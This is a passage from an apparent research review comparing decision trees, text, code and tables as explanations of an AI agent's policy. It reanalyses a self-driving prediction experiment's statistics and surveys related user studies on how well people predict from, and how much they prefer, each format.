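| Tree over simplified text, right answers | 1.257 | 0.245 |
| Tree over templated text, right answers | 1.138 | 0.095 |

If the article's main estimates apply only to experienced people, the score advantage of both tree and code nearly disappears for the majority. A separate model of the number of right answers shows the same pattern. This reading is an inference from the published figures, and no version of the article states it.

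The standard errors also suggest that the averages describe only the 46 experienced people, not all participants. The article gives a standard error of 0.374 for the difference between the tree and simplified text, and 0.355 for the difference between the tree and templated text. With about a dozen experienced people per format, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.9, which is ordinary for a four-question test. If the averages covered all participants, with 58 per format, the standard error could be at most about 0.37, because scores between 0 and 4 have a standard deviation of at most about 2. Scores vary that much only when half the people get every question right and half get none, so nearly everyone would have had to score 0 or 4 to produce the reported figures.

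The number of predictors also fits. Tambwekar and colleagues report eight in the regression for right answers. Four formats need three predictors, because one format serves as the baseline. Right answers in the first round and computer science experience add one each, and the interactions between format and experience add the other three. Other combinations could also give eight, so this is only supporting evidence. The model accounts for about 17% of the variation in right answers, based on its reported test statistic, so most of the difference in how well people predicted came from factors outside the model.

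If the inference is correct, the article's strongest numbers come from comparing groups of about a dozen people. Groups that small can easily differ by chance in how well they start. The model for right answers adjusts for the first round, but format is the only significant factor listed for the score model. The average advantage across all participants would also be much smaller than the main estimates. Weighting the two groups by their size gives about 0.45 more right answers with the tree than with simplified text, and 0.30 more than with templated text.

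One measure fits this pattern less well. For right answers weighted by confidence, Tambwekar and colleagues write that experience *further* increased the tree's lead, by 0.343 over simplified text and 0.318 over templated text. The word "further" suggests that inexperienced people also did better with the tree on this measure. They may have been more confident in their right answers without getting many more right. The journal article's text reports significant effects of experience, but the article doesn't list experience among the significant factors for any prediction measure.

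For people without technical training, the estimates for trees are slightly positive, and with about 46 people per format they are compatible with a modest benefit. But they don't support telling a designer that an ordinary passenger will predict a self-driving car much better from a tree. The experience measure is also rough because participants rated themselves. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest replacing the rating with a short competency quiz.

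### Did watching a crash affect predictions?

People who watched the video of the agent crashing had a worse attitude towards the agent in the survey, but watching it had no significant effect on their prediction scores. The abstract of the 2024 article lists watching the crash among the factors that can significantly affect both the perception and the usefulness of an explanation, but the results support only the effect on perception.

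A bad first impression could have made predictions worse, by leading people to distrust the explanation and ignore it, or better, by warning them that the car does not always drive sensibly. If both happened, they could have cancelled out, leaving no overall effect. Tambwekar and Gombolay mention a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which people who first saw the agent fail made less accurate decisions. That study used explanations of single moves, so its result doesn't directly contradict theirs.

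### Weaknesses of the design

Answering the same questions twice should not favour one format over another, even if it encourages people to keep their first answers. But no group answered twice without an explanation, so the experiment cannot separate the benefit of an explanation from the benefit of a second try. It can show that the tree worked better than simplified text, but not how much better simplified text was than no explanation.

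Reusing the clips also limits what the second round measures. A participant may use the explanation to settle one doubtful case without learning how the car would behave elsewhere. New clips would have tested for that learning, but the researchers would have had to make sure both sets were equally hard.

Another weakness is that all participants saw the same policy and the same four clips. The standard errors only cover variation between participants, so they don't show how much the results would change with different policies or questions, and recruiting more people would not solve this. If the four clips happened to depend on rules near the end of the text, the tree would have an advantage that it might not have with other clips. An experiment with several policies and many clips, drawn at random for each participant, could separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples.

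The experiment also tested only one size of policy. With a smaller policy, every format might be easy enough. A much larger tree might not fit on a screen, and readers would then lose the overview that makes a branch easy to follow. The article has no evidence on either case, and it covers only driving. Tambwekar and Gombolay expect their findings to carry over to other agents that act step by step, but acknowledge that each domain has its own complications.

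It is unclear whether a crowd worker or a grammar wrote the templated text. If a worker wrote it, it may have performed poorly because of that person's phrasing. An intermediate version, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), describes the text as coming from a template, as the journal article does. All three versions report 231 participants and the same main estimates, so they evidently describe the same experiment.

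The versions also differ in how they describe the statistics. The first version reports running the regressions without AIC, a criterion for deciding which factors to keep in a model, and the later versions report using it, but the estimates are identical. The first version also reports that the model for right answers passed a check for normally distributed errors (p = 0.08). The journal article lists a p-value below 0.05 for the same model, which would normally count as failing. A mild failure matters little when comparing averages in large groups, but it matters more if the main estimates rest on a dozen people per format.

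The researchers also dropped people before the analysis if they had submitted the survey more than once, given vague answers to open questions, or chosen the same answer throughout a block of the survey. Such filters are common in online studies and probably improved the data. They could still affect the comparison if one format frustrated people into careless answers more often than another, because its results would then leave out the people who struggled with it most.

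Researchers with access to the data could quickly settle several of these questions. For example, they could count the right answers the 185 inexperienced people gave with each format, or check whether the tree's lead came from a single clip. But the data are confidential under the study's ethics approval, so researchers who want to check the estimates have to ask the first author for access.

### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

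No one appears to have published a replication. Tambwekar's dissertation includes the highway experiment as one chapter, but its later chapters on explanations use different tasks. One is about guiding a car through a city and another is about the board game Risk, and both examine how to adapt explanations to individual people.

In the city experiment, which comes closest to answering this question, people made fewer mistakes with sentences than with highlighted images or decision trees. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*, asked 30 people to direct a simulated car through a grid of streets with roadblocks. At each junction, an assistant recommended a turn and justified it in one of the three formats. Each participant used all three in turn. About 30% of the recommendations were wrong, and participants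 had learned to recognise the faulty explanations that came with them, for instance by a mention of the weather.

That result conflicts with the highway experiment's, but the difference in tasks could explain why. The highway participants had to work out an action from a complete set of rules. In the city experiment, Silva and colleagues gave people a recommended action and asked them to decide whether to accept it. A suspicious word is easier to spot in a single sentence than among the several labels in a tree. The researchers also wrote all the explanations by hand, and each sentence justified only one turn. The experiment therefore compared trees with short local explanations, and did not test whether a paragraph describing a whole policy would do any better than it did on the highway.

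## Do people prefer the formats that help them predict?

People do not reliably prefer the formats that help them predict. In the highway experiment, people who received the simplified text rated their format more useful than people who received the decision tree did, although the tree group predicted more of the car's actions. Tambwekar and Gombolay call this a trade-off between preference and performance. Their survey results support a narrower claim than their summary suggests, and the people who liked the text may not be the same people who predicted better with the tree.

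### The survey in the highway experiment

After the second round of predictions, participants described their experience with their explanation in their own words. They then rated 16 statements that Tambwekar and Gombolay adapted from other researchers' survey about online government services, replacing "e-service" with "explainable agent" throughout. That survey was based on the Technology Acceptance Model, a widely used way of asking whether people expect a new technology to be useful and easy to use, and it also covered trust.

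| Scale | Statements | Example | Differences between formats reported in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 3 | "Using this explainable agent will improve my performance" | Simplified text above tree and code |
| Ease of use | 3 | "This explainable agent would be easy to use" | Tree and both texts above code |
| Attitude | 4 | "Using this explainable agent is a good idea" | No pair of formats singled out |
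| Intention to use | 3 | Would use it "rather than an agent with no explanation" | Simplified text above code |
| Trust | 3 | "This explainable agent is reliable" | None |

Participants rated statements about the agent, not about the format of its explanation. Someone who thinks the car drives badly could disagree that using it is a good idea, even if the tree was clear. Each participant also saw only one format, so nobody chose between a tree and a paragraph, and "preference" here means that one group gave higher ratings than another.

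People found code harder to use than any other format (p < 0.001). They also rated it lower than the simplified text on usefulness and intention to use.

The evidence that people prefer text to trees is much weaker, since it comes from only one of the two texts and one of the five scales. The templated text has no reported advantage over the tree on any measure, and the article reports no difference in ease of use between the tree and either text. In their discussion, Tambwekar and Gombolay write that participants found language more useful (p < 0.001), but that p-value comes from the comparison with code. For the comparison with the tree, the estimate is 29.1 (standard error 12.5), which gives a p-value of about 0.02. That would not meet the stricter threshold for six comparisons, though the tree's lead in correct answers would.

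Some of the statistics are also reported oddly. For intention to use, the article names the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two ratings from the same person, although each person rated only one format. The researchers may have meant the similarly named rank-sum test. The table of model checks also seems to have its signs reversed for normality, since it lists trust as passing, while the trust model failed according to the text. Reversed signs would also explain the conflicting reports about the model for right answers.

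### Why the usefulness estimates are so large

Simplified text led code by 47.6 on usefulness and led the tree by 29.1. These are not rating points. Before fitting the model, Tambwekar and Gombolay applied a Box-Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses a scale so that the errors come closer to a normal distribution. It replaces each rating y with

(y^λ − 1) ÷ λ

where λ is a number chosen to fit the data. Suppose that three answers add up to a total between 3 and 21, and that λ is 2. A rise from 15 to 18 then becomes a rise from 112 to 161.5, or 49.5 units. A rise from 6 to 9 is just as large in rating points but becomes only 22.5 units. The transformation keeps the order of the ratings, so a positive estimate still means a higher rating, but 47.6 can't be turned back into points without knowing λ and the starting rating.

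The estimates may not be averages over all participants either. Greater computer science experience reduced the simplified text's lead over code by 19.7, with a standard error of 6.6. If the model had simply split people into two groups, its estimate of how much the lead differed between them could not have been more precise than its estimate of the lead in one of them, which has a standard error of 12.5. The model therefore probably used the four-point experience scale as a number. If the scale ran from 1 to 4, the 47.6 would describe an imaginary person at zero, and the lead for real participants would be:

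| Self-rated experience | Simplified text's lead over code (transformed units) |
|---|---|
| 1 (very inexperienced) | 28.0 |
| 2 | 8.3 |
| 3 | −11.4 |
| 4 (very experienced) | −31.1 |

This is an inference from the standard errors, and another numerical factor in the model could produce a similar pattern. But it agrees with Tambwekar and Gombolay's stated conclusion that experience makes people less favourable to text relative to code. They found the same tendency for ease of use and attitude.

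### Crashes, learning styles and comments

The crash video lowered attitude ratings by 12.0 transformed units but did not significantly change ratings of usefulness, ease of use or intention to use. It may have affected trust, but the model that indicated an effect failed its normality check, so Tambwekar and Gombolay draw no conclusion.

Learning style made no significant difference to the ratings either, so the experiment doesn't support giving trees to visual learners and text to verbal learners.

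Participants' comments varied, even about the same format. One person called the code "functionally useless" for the task. One reader of the simplified text said that "some of the sentences could have been combined", while another said that it "really helped". One person struggled with the tree and wanted animated instructions, but another said it drew attention to the other car that mattered most to the agent's decision. Tambwekar and Gombolay chose these comments as illustrations and give no counts, so the comments can suggest reasons for the ratings but not how common each reason was.

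### Why might people like a format that helps them less?

One possible reason is that people mistake the ease of reading fluent text for understanding. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, connects this with the illusion of explanatory depth, laypeople's tendency to overrate how well they understand complex systems. There is evidence that explanations can create false impressions. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) studied systems that answer questions about images and had a weakness with colour. The researchers expected explanations to expose the weakness, but people who saw explanations rated the systems' colour recognition higher.

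A demanding explanation can make readers feel they understand less by showing them what they don't know. *Better Together?* (2024) cites earlier work in which dense explanations of a model's workings improved people's measured understanding but lowered their own estimate of it. In the study's own sessions, most participants reported no change in their understanding after seeing explanations, although they described in conversation how it had improved. The researchers think people discovered gaps in their understanding, filled some and realised they could not fill them all.

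Something similar could have happened with the highway tree, which shows all eight endings at once, but the highway experiment didn't test this. If fluency were the main reason, people would probably also have found the texts easier to use than the tree, and no such difference appeared.

The idea that code puts off non-programmers has better support, from both the comments and the effect of experience on the ratings. It explains why code did badly in the survey, but it does little to explain the result for the tree, which people found easier to use than code.

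Another plausible reason for the gap is the lack of feedback. In the published procedure, participants never found out which of their predictions were right, so someone who predicted better because of the tree had no way of knowing it. Nobody has tested this explanation by giving feedback to half the participants and comparing their ratings.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that some feedback may not be enough to make people's ratings of explanations track how accurately they predict. In its experiment, 200 people were asked to predict how a simulated AI would classify a curve. A highlighted region showed which part of the curve had supposedly decided the class, and the researchers shifted it so that it overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Participants learned the right answer after each of 20 practice predictions, then made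 20 more without feedback. Their ratings tracked their accuracy only when the highlighting was fully correct.

That finding is exploratory, and part of it may be a statistical effect. At 70% and 55% overlap, nearly everyone's accuracy was close to chance, so there was little real difference for the ratings to reflect. Still, it suggests that users may not be able to tell whether an explanation works when it comes from an imperfect surrogate of the agent.

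The gap between preference and prediction could also come partly from averaging over different people. The interaction estimates suggest that most of the tree's advantage in prediction came from the 46 participants with computer science experience, while text was most popular, at least relative to code, among people with little experience. If both patterns hold, the averages would show a gap even if few individuals preferred a format they predicted poorly with. Tambwekar and Gombolay could check this by correlating each person's ratings with their number of correct answers, but they report only comparisons between groups.

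### Matching the format to the person

Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that systems should adapt explanations to their users. This requires showing each person several formats to find out which ones they like and which ones help them.

In *The Design and Preliminary Results of a User Study*, Tambwekar, Silva and Gombolay (2023) studied 17 people in the city driving task. A sometimes faulty assistant recommended turns and justified each one with a sentence, a decision tree or a saliency map. The researchers counted how often participants accepted wrong advice, which they call inappropriate compliance, and asked participants to rank the formats.

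On average, people ranked sentences first, maps second and trees last. They also accepted wrong advice less often with sentences than with maps. But about 20% of participants preferred trees to maps, and five of the 17 did best with a format other than sentences. Several people did worst with the format they liked most.

These individual results are weak evidence that people need different formats. Each person completed only three navigation tasks per format, so a few lucky or unlucky guesses at junctions could decide which format looked best. Even if sentences were slightly better for everybody, some participants would do better with another format by chance. Repeating the study with the same people would show whether each person's best format stays the same.

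The 30-person city experiment by Silva and colleagues appears to be the completed version of this study, and it produced the same ranking. Trees came last even though people made fewer consecutive mistakes with them than with the other two formats, perhaps because a tree made it easier to see what had gone wrong. Trees also took longer to read, which may be one reason people disliked them. When the researchers grouped people by favourite format, no group did significantly better with its favourite.

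Silva and colleagues then built a system that chooses a format at every junction. It keeps two sets of probabilities for each person. One favours formats that the person has said they want to see again, and the other favours formats with which the person has made few wrong turns. The system mixes them:

d_B = λ d_P + (1 − λ) d_T

Here d_P holds the preference probabilities, d_T holds the performance probabilities, and λ is the weight on preference (unrelated to the λ in the Box-Cox formula). A neural network predicts which way the person is about to turn. λ is the probability the network assigns to the predicted turn if that turn is the best one, and 1 minus that probability if it is a wrong one.

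Suppose someone likes sentences but makes fewer mistakes with trees. The preference probabilities are 0.7 for sentences, 0.2 for maps and 0.1 for trees, and the performance probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. When the network predicts a 90% chance that the person will turn correctly, λ is 0.9, and the system shows a sentence with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65 and a tree with probability 0.15. When it predicts an 80% chance of a wrong turn, λ drops to 0.2, the probability of a sentence falls to 0.30 and that of a tree rises to 0.50.

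Sixty people tried this balanced system and one alternative each, completing three tasks with each of the two.

| Alternative | People | Result for the balanced system |
|---|---|---|
| Preference only | 12 | Less wrong advice accepted (p = 0.018), fewer extra steps (p = 0.038), but fewer requests to see the same format again (p = 0.020) |
| Random format | 12 | Less wrong advice accepted (p = 0.033), better rated for meeting preferences (p = 0.036) |
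| Performance only | 24 | No significant difference |
| Sentences only | 12 | No significant difference |

Giving people the explanations they preferred therefore led them to accept more bad advice. During the tasks, people responded more positively to the preference-only system, but afterwards their ratings leaned towards the balanced one, though not significantly (p = 0.117). This is only weak evidence that people judge a format differently once they have seen how well they did with it. Unlike the highway participants, they had some feedback, because a wrong turn could lead straight into a roadblock.

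The experiment doesn't show that balancing is worth the extra effort. The balanced system did no better than the one that ignored preferences, on either mistakes or ratings, and no better than showing everyone sentences. Silva and colleagues conclude that it is no worse than sentences alone, but a comparison with 12 people could easily miss a real difference. They also ran many tests, and most of the significant p-values are between 0.02 and 0.04.

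The system also relied on information that would often be missing in practice, namely the best turn at every junction and continual feedback on whether people liked each explanation. Its explanations still covered only single turns, not a whole policy.

### What ratings are good for

Some researchers still rely on ratings alone to evaluate explanations. In *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents*, Merhout and Inclezan (2026) built a program that explains the decisions of an agent that schedules hospital nurses. If a user asks why Zelda has 3 February off, the program reruns the scheduler with that day off forbidden and reports which rule the new schedule would break, in this case Zelda's preference for having her days off start on a Saturday.

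In an evaluation of the explanations, 12 people saw two examples and were asked whether each one made sense. For each example, nine said yes without having to reread it. Nobody had to predict a scheduling decision, such as whether another nurse would get the same day off.

The second example shows a limit of asking such a question. A user asks why Howard is not on the day shift on 8 February, and the program answers that all possible schedules with that change would break a rule. But the scheduler had not checked them all. The program stops the search if it takes too long and uses the latest schedule it has found. A note warns that other schedules might break different rules, but the search did not rule out a schedule that breaks none. Every participant said that the explanation made sense, three of them after rereading it, although they had no way to tell whether it was true.

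*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) also relied on self-reports. Adding AI-written text to charts that explain models raised 128 people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale, though the researchers acknowledge that this could be an illusion. Other recent work combines self-reports with tests. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) had people identify an agent's goal and give ratings, and *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) collected both preferences and next-action predictions.

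Ratings do provide information that prediction scores lack. Five of Merhout and Inclezan's 12 participants wanted more information about Howard's shift, which shows the designers what to improve. Ratings can also indicate whether people are willing to use an explanation, and people can't use a tree to predict actions if they refuse to read it. Gyevnar and Towers argue that researchers should also measure whether an explanation changes what people do, which they call its actionability.

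The highway ratings are limited even as a measure of willingness, because people gave them after one short session with an unfamiliar agent and had nothing at stake. Tambwekar and Gombolay suggest a study over several days, since someone who dislikes a tree at first may come to prefer it with practice.

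## Do other experiments also favour decision trees?

Trees did well in several other experiments, but not all. Decision tables beat trees in a comparison of classifiers, and people who had to judge a robot's rules as a whole did no better with a tree than with a formula. The task seems to matter at least as much as the layout of the rules.

### Looking up one case in a set of rules

In *Written Information*, Wright and Reid (1973) compared four ways of presenting written rules: bureaucratic prose, short sentences, a logical tree and a table. People used the invented rules to solve problems about which form of space travel to choose, depending on whether time was short, whether money was short and how long the journey was. They were slower and made more mistakes with the prose than with the other formats. The tree worked best for harder problems and the table for easier ones.

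The usual explanation for the tree's success is that readers can skip the branches that don't apply, as in the invented highway tree. In the space travel rules, for example, distance doesn't matter to someone who is short of time. If the tree starts with time, that traveller has to answer only one more question, about money. Someone working from prose has to read the sentences about distance to find out that they don't apply.

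A table works differently. The invented highway policy looks like this as a decision table. A dash means that the answer makes no difference.

| Car ahead close? | Car ahead slower? | Left lane free? | Right lane free? | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | yes | yes | – | Move left |
| yes | no | yes | – | Keep going |
| yes | – | no | yes | Move right |
| yes | – | no | no | Slow down |
| no | yes | no | – | Keep going |
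| no | no | – | yes | Move right |
| no | no | – | no | Speed up |

The table has seven rows, one fewer than the tree's eight leaves, because the tree repeats a rule that the table lists once. The car moves left whenever the car ahead is slower and the left lane is free, whether or not the car ahead is close. The tree tests closeness first, so this rule appears on both sides of that test. Having the rule in a single row also makes it easier to answer a question like "when does the car move left?"

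The quicker layout for a single prediction probably depends on what the reader already knows. A reader who knows all four facts can scan for the matching row. If the reader has to judge each fact from a video clip, the tree may work better, because each path uses only three of the four facts and shows which one to check next.

This could be one reason why tables did best in a later comparison. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans and colleagues (2011) had people solve problems using classifiers presented as decision tables, binary decision trees, ordinary if-then rules or "oblique" rules, whose conditions combine several features in one weighted sum. People answered more accurately, quickly and confidently with tables than with the other formats, and voted tables the easiest to use. A question about a classifier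 usually supplies all the facts at once, such as an applicant's age, income and debts, so a tree saves the reader little work in gathering them.

Participants' preferences matched their performance in that experiment, unlike in the highway experiment. The highway experiment didn't test a table, so we can't tell from it whether a table would have beaten the tree there too.

### Writing rules down and turning them into code

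Decision tables did worst in a set of programming experiments. Vessey and Weber's *Structured tools and conditional logic* (1986) compared them with decision trees and *structured English*, a restricted form of English that sets out conditions with fixed words such as "if" and "else". Structured English closely resembles the simplified text in the highway experiment.

The participants were 124 volunteer students of information systems and computer science, who did three exercises:

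1. They read a description of some rules in ordinary prose and wrote the rules out in one of the three formats.
2. They received rules already written in one of the formats and converted them into COBOL, a programming language for business software.
3. They started from prose, wrote the rules out in one of the formats, and then converted their own version into COBOL.

The researchers timed each exercise and counted two kinds of mistakes, those that broke the grammar of the language and those that changed what the rules meant.

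The exercises separate two mental steps. Taxonomizing, as Vessey and Weber call it, is working out which conditions lead to which action. Sequencing is putting those combinations into an order that a computer can run line by line. Participants taxonomized best with trees, followed by structured English and then tables. They sequenced equally well with trees and structured English, and worse with tables.

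A tree might help with the first step by exposing cases the rules leave out. Suppose a shop's rules state that trade customers get 10% off, or 15% if they order more than 100 items, and that other customers get 5% off orders of more than 100 items. Someone who draws this as a tree starts with "trade customer?" and puts "more than 100 items?" under both answers. The tree has four endings, but the rules give a discount for only three, so the writer has to decide what ordinary customers with small orders get. Someone writing the rules in structured English can leave out the last "else" without noticing.

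But a full decision table would expose the same gap, and tables still did worst, so the tree's lead in the first step can't come only from showing every case. The poor result for tables in the second step is easier to understand. A program has to test conditions in some order. A tree already provides that order, but the rows of a table can stand in any order, so a programmer working from a table has to choose one.

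None of these exercises asked students to predict what the rules would do in a particular case, so they provide limited evidence about explaining agents. The second exercise comes closest because students worked from a finished set of rules, and the tree had no advantage over structured English there. This fits the idea that trees help by letting readers skip branches, since someone converting a whole set of rules into code can't skip any. In the highway experiment, where readers could skip branches, the tree did better than the indented text.

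All the students also had some training in computing. The highway estimates suggest that people with such training gain much more from a decision tree than others do, so the result may not hold for the general public.

### Judging everything a robot might do

Decision trees offered no detectable benefit when people had to judge all the behaviour that a set of rules allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) asked 62 people whether a robot that obeyed certain rules would always win a game of capture the flag. Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between people.

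The game took place on a grid, where the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it back to its home area while avoiding the red robots, which never moved. Each question showed a starting position and a *specification*, a list of conditions that the blue team's plan had to meet. Participants picked one of three answers: every plan that meets the conditions wins, some plan that meets them loses, or no plan can meet them. They also rated their confidence.

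The specifications were in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that have to hold over time. G means "at every moment" and F means "at some moment". Each is followed by a time window, so a condition that begins with F and the window from 0 to 20 has to come true at least once in the first 20 steps. Participants saw some specifications as raw formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. After instruction and practice with feedback on all three formats, each person answered 30 questions from a pool of 60. They earned $5 plus 67 cents for each correct answer, and the best performers could earn another $25.

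Someone choosing at random among three answers would be right a third of the time. But half of the 60 specifications were valid, meaning they guaranteed a win, so a person who answered "valid" to everything would have been right about half the time, slightly more often than the participants were.

More often than not, participants judged the specification valid, even when it allowed the blue team to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped once they found one winning plan, instead of considering every plan the specification allowed.

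An invented specification shows how easily that can go wrong. Suppose the robot starts at home and has to meet three conditions:

- It never touches a red robot.
- It is at the flag at some moment in the first 20 steps.
- It is at home at some moment in the first 20 steps.

The specification is not valid, because the robot can obey all three conditions without winning. The robot was already at home when the game began, so it met the third condition before it moved. It can then walk to the flag and stay there. The specification reads like a description of a win, and most readers will picture the robot fetching the flag and carrying it home, which does win.

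Predicting the next action is much easier in principle, because the reader only has to find the one action that fits the current state. A specification only rules out some plans and leaves the robot free to follow any of the others. If the robot can stay put or move in four directions, there are up to 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, sequences of 20 moves. Rather than check them one by one, a reader who answers "valid" needs an argument that covers every sequence the conditions allow, and a single overlooked exception makes the answer wrong.

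The task also removes a tree's main advantage, which is that readers can skip branches. The capture-the-flag trees tested conditions on the robot's plan, such as whether the robot reaches a place in time. Different plans give different answers, so a reader considering all plans has to keep several branches in mind. This is an inference from the design, since the experiment didn't record how people read the trees.

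Siu and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the three formats, but they found no significant effect of format. The 62 participants gave 1,860 answers, or about 620 per format if each format came up equally often. By a rough calculation, that many answers would probably reveal a difference of eight percentage points between two formats. A lead as large as the highway tree's reported 31 points or so over simplified text would have been hard to miss. Smaller differences remain possible. If people answered "valid" mostly out of habit, no format could have helped them much.

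Unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem, because the English version spelled them out. Training didn't solve it either. People who knew more about formal methods, which use logic to specify and check systems, scored somewhat better (a rank correlation of 0.28). But the 13 who rated themselves as familiar with formal methods were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Afterwards, participants tended to rate the English version above the others. They disagreed most about the tree, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest.

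Some evidence suggests that having to consider all plans made the task harder. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people decided whether one given sequence of events satisfied a logical formula. Those participants were right more often. However, they chose between two answers instead of three, and all of them had studied or worked with that kind of logic, so the difference in scores can't be attributed to the task alone.

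The result matters because researchers often describe logical specifications as readable without checking whether they are. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this about temporal logic. None had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

### Explaining an agent's decisions in pictures and in text

Silva, Killian and colleagues trained differentiable trees as policies and ran a user study. They asked people to use a decision tree, a rule list or a neural network to work out what policies for the cart pole task would do. People found the tree and the list easier to interpret than the network (p < 0.001). This supports using rules but gives little evidence about how to lay them out, because almost any set of short rules would be easier to follow than a network, which requires multiplying and adding many numbers by hand.

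A comparison of visual and textual explanations came out strongly in favour of the visual ones, but it used only ten people and changed more than the format. Mishra, Soni and colleagues (2021), in *Why?*, present PolicyExplainer, a program that lets people question an agent about its policy. It fits a decision tree to the policy and uses the tree to answer three kinds of question:

- **Why did the agent take this action?** The program finds the path through the tree for the current state. It combines the tests on each feature into one range of values and draws the result as a coloured line through the features that matter.
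- **Why not another action?** It finds the most similar state in which the agent would take the other action, and draws both paths together so that the user can see where they separate.
- **When does the agent take this action?** It finds the three paths to that action that cover the most states.

Users therefore never see the whole tree. When they ask a "why" question, the program shows only a single path, which removes more irrelevant branches than a printed tree can. The fitted trees had a fidelity of at least 99%.

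For the text version, Mishra and colleagues adapted Hayes and Shah's program, which lets a robot describe its policy in words. Ten computer science graduate students with little or no experience of reinforcement learning tried both versions in a balanced order. The agent was a taxi that had to pick up a passenger on a five-by-five grid and drive to a destination. With each version, the students looked at nine explanations, three for each kind of question, and said when they thought they understood the agent's reason.

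| Question | Average time, visual | Average time, text |
|---|---|---|
| Why? | 39.7 seconds | 97.8 seconds |
| Why not? | 58.5 seconds | 86.9 seconds |
| When? | 56.2 seconds | 55.8 seconds |

Students gave up on many of the text explanations, so the times for text are hard to interpret. If they gave up on the hardest ones, the average time for the rest makes the text look quicker to understand than it was. That may be why the two versions seem equal for "when" questions.

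All ten students said they preferred the visual version. On a seven-point scale for how easy the explanations were to understand, they all rated it 6 or 7, and none rated the text above 5.

But the two versions didn't contain the same information. The text listed every condition under which the answer held, while the pictures showed one path or the three most common ones. Several students complained about the length of the text, and a shorter text might have pleased them as much as the pictures did. The students could also use other parts of PolicyExplainer, such as a drawing of the taxi's route, to make sense of its answers. So the study shows that people preferred a short, selective picture with supporting displays to a long, exhaustive text, but not how much of that preference came from the picture.

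The students also did not have to predict what the taxi would do next, so the times measure only how long they took to feel that they understood.

An online experiment with 280 people gives a better comparison of pictures and text, although it covers classifiers instead of agents. One classifier predicted a person's risk of obesity, and the other predicted a defendant's risk of reoffending. For each of four cases, participants made their own prediction, saw the classifier's prediction with an explanation, and picked out the features they thought the classifier had used. Some explanations were rules, some listed how much each feature counted, and some were *counterfactual*, which means they described what would have to change for the prediction to change. The researchers presented each kind both as text and as a graphic. For each classifier, 20 people saw each combination and another 20 saw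 no explanation.

The researchers scored the choices by *precision*, the share of a person's chosen features that were in the explanation, and *recall*, the share of the explanation's features that the person chose. If an explanation names four features and a person chooses five, including three of those four, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/4.

Whether people saw text or a graphic made no significant difference to precision. For the obesity classifier, people's recall of the features was higher with text when the explanation was a rule or a list of feature weights, but higher with a graphic when it was counterfactual. There was no such pattern for the reoffending classifier. In the obesity task, people who had first disagreed with the classifier also gained more confidence from graphics than from text.

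So a graphic was not better in general, and for rules it was somewhat worse on one measure. But these were short explanations of single predictions. When an explanation has only a few conditions, one sentence can state them all, and there are few irrelevant branches to skip. The city driving experiment, in which short sentences beat trees, is consistent with this. Identifying the features an explanation mentions is also easier than using them to predict, since a person can name the right features without knowing which values lead to which result.

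### Where the results agree

| Experiment | What people had to do | What worked best |
|---|---|---|
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Predict a car's next actions | Tree ahead of both texts, mainly for people with computing experience |
| Wright and Reid | Apply travel rules to a case | Tree for harder problems, table for easier ones |
| Huysmans and colleagues | Solve problems with a classifier's rules | Table |
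| Vessey and Weber | Work out rules from prose and write them down | Tree |
| Vessey and Weber | Turn finished rules into code | Tree and structured English equally |
| Siu and colleagues | Judge whether a specification guarantees a win | No significant difference |
| Silva, Killian and colleagues | Work out a cart pole policy's actions | Tree and rule list ahead of the neural network |
| Mishra and colleagues | Read and rate explanations of a taxi's actions | Picture of selected paths ahead of long text |
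| Online experiment with 280 people | Pick out the features a classifier used | Mixed: text for rules in one of two subject areas |

The most consistent result is that people did better with trees or tables than with running text when they had to look up one case in a set of rules with many branches. This held in the 1973, 2011 and highway experiments, even though the rules concerned imaginary spaceships, classifiers and cars. Trees had a smaller advantage over text, or none, when people had to deal with every branch at once, as in converting rules to code or checking all of a robot's plans, and when the explanation was so short that there was little to skip. The exception is writing rules down from prose, where people had to cover every case and still did best with trees.

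This pattern comes from comparing experiments that differ in many ways besides the task, so it is plausible but untested. It also doesn't show whether trees or tables are better in general. The two came out in opposite orders in the experiments by Huysmans and colleagues and by Vessey and Weber, and none of the experiments with agents included a table. For showing people a policy with a handful of yes-or-no features, there is good reason to avoid a paragraph, but no evidence yet that a tree would work better than a table.

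## What makes an explanation hard to follow besides its format?

Long rules, negations, newly defined terms and unfamiliar subjects can make an explanation harder to use in any format. Some of these factors add many seconds to the time readers take to answer each question. Most experiments on these factors kept the format fixed, so they don't directly show whether the factors matter more than the choice between a tree and a paragraph.

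### One rule in several logical forms

A rule for a single action can take many equivalent forms. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of the Knowledge Compilation Map*, Booth, Muise and Shah (2019) tested whether the form matters. They used Hayes and Shah's method to describe when an agent takes each action. In one example, a car merges left when no vehicle is to its left and one is in front, or when no vehicle is to its left and one is to its right.

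This is *disjunctive normal form*, a list of alternatives in which each alternative is a set of conditions that must all hold. Researchers often assume that it is the easiest form to read. Here are two other ways to write the same rule:

- No vehicle is to the left, and a vehicle is in front or to the right.
- None of these is true: a vehicle is to the left; there is neither a vehicle in front nor one to the right.

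Suppose there is a vehicle in front and nothing on either side. With the original wording, the reader can stop after the first alternative because it is true. With the last version, the reader has to work out that both statements are false, and then that the answer is therefore "yes".

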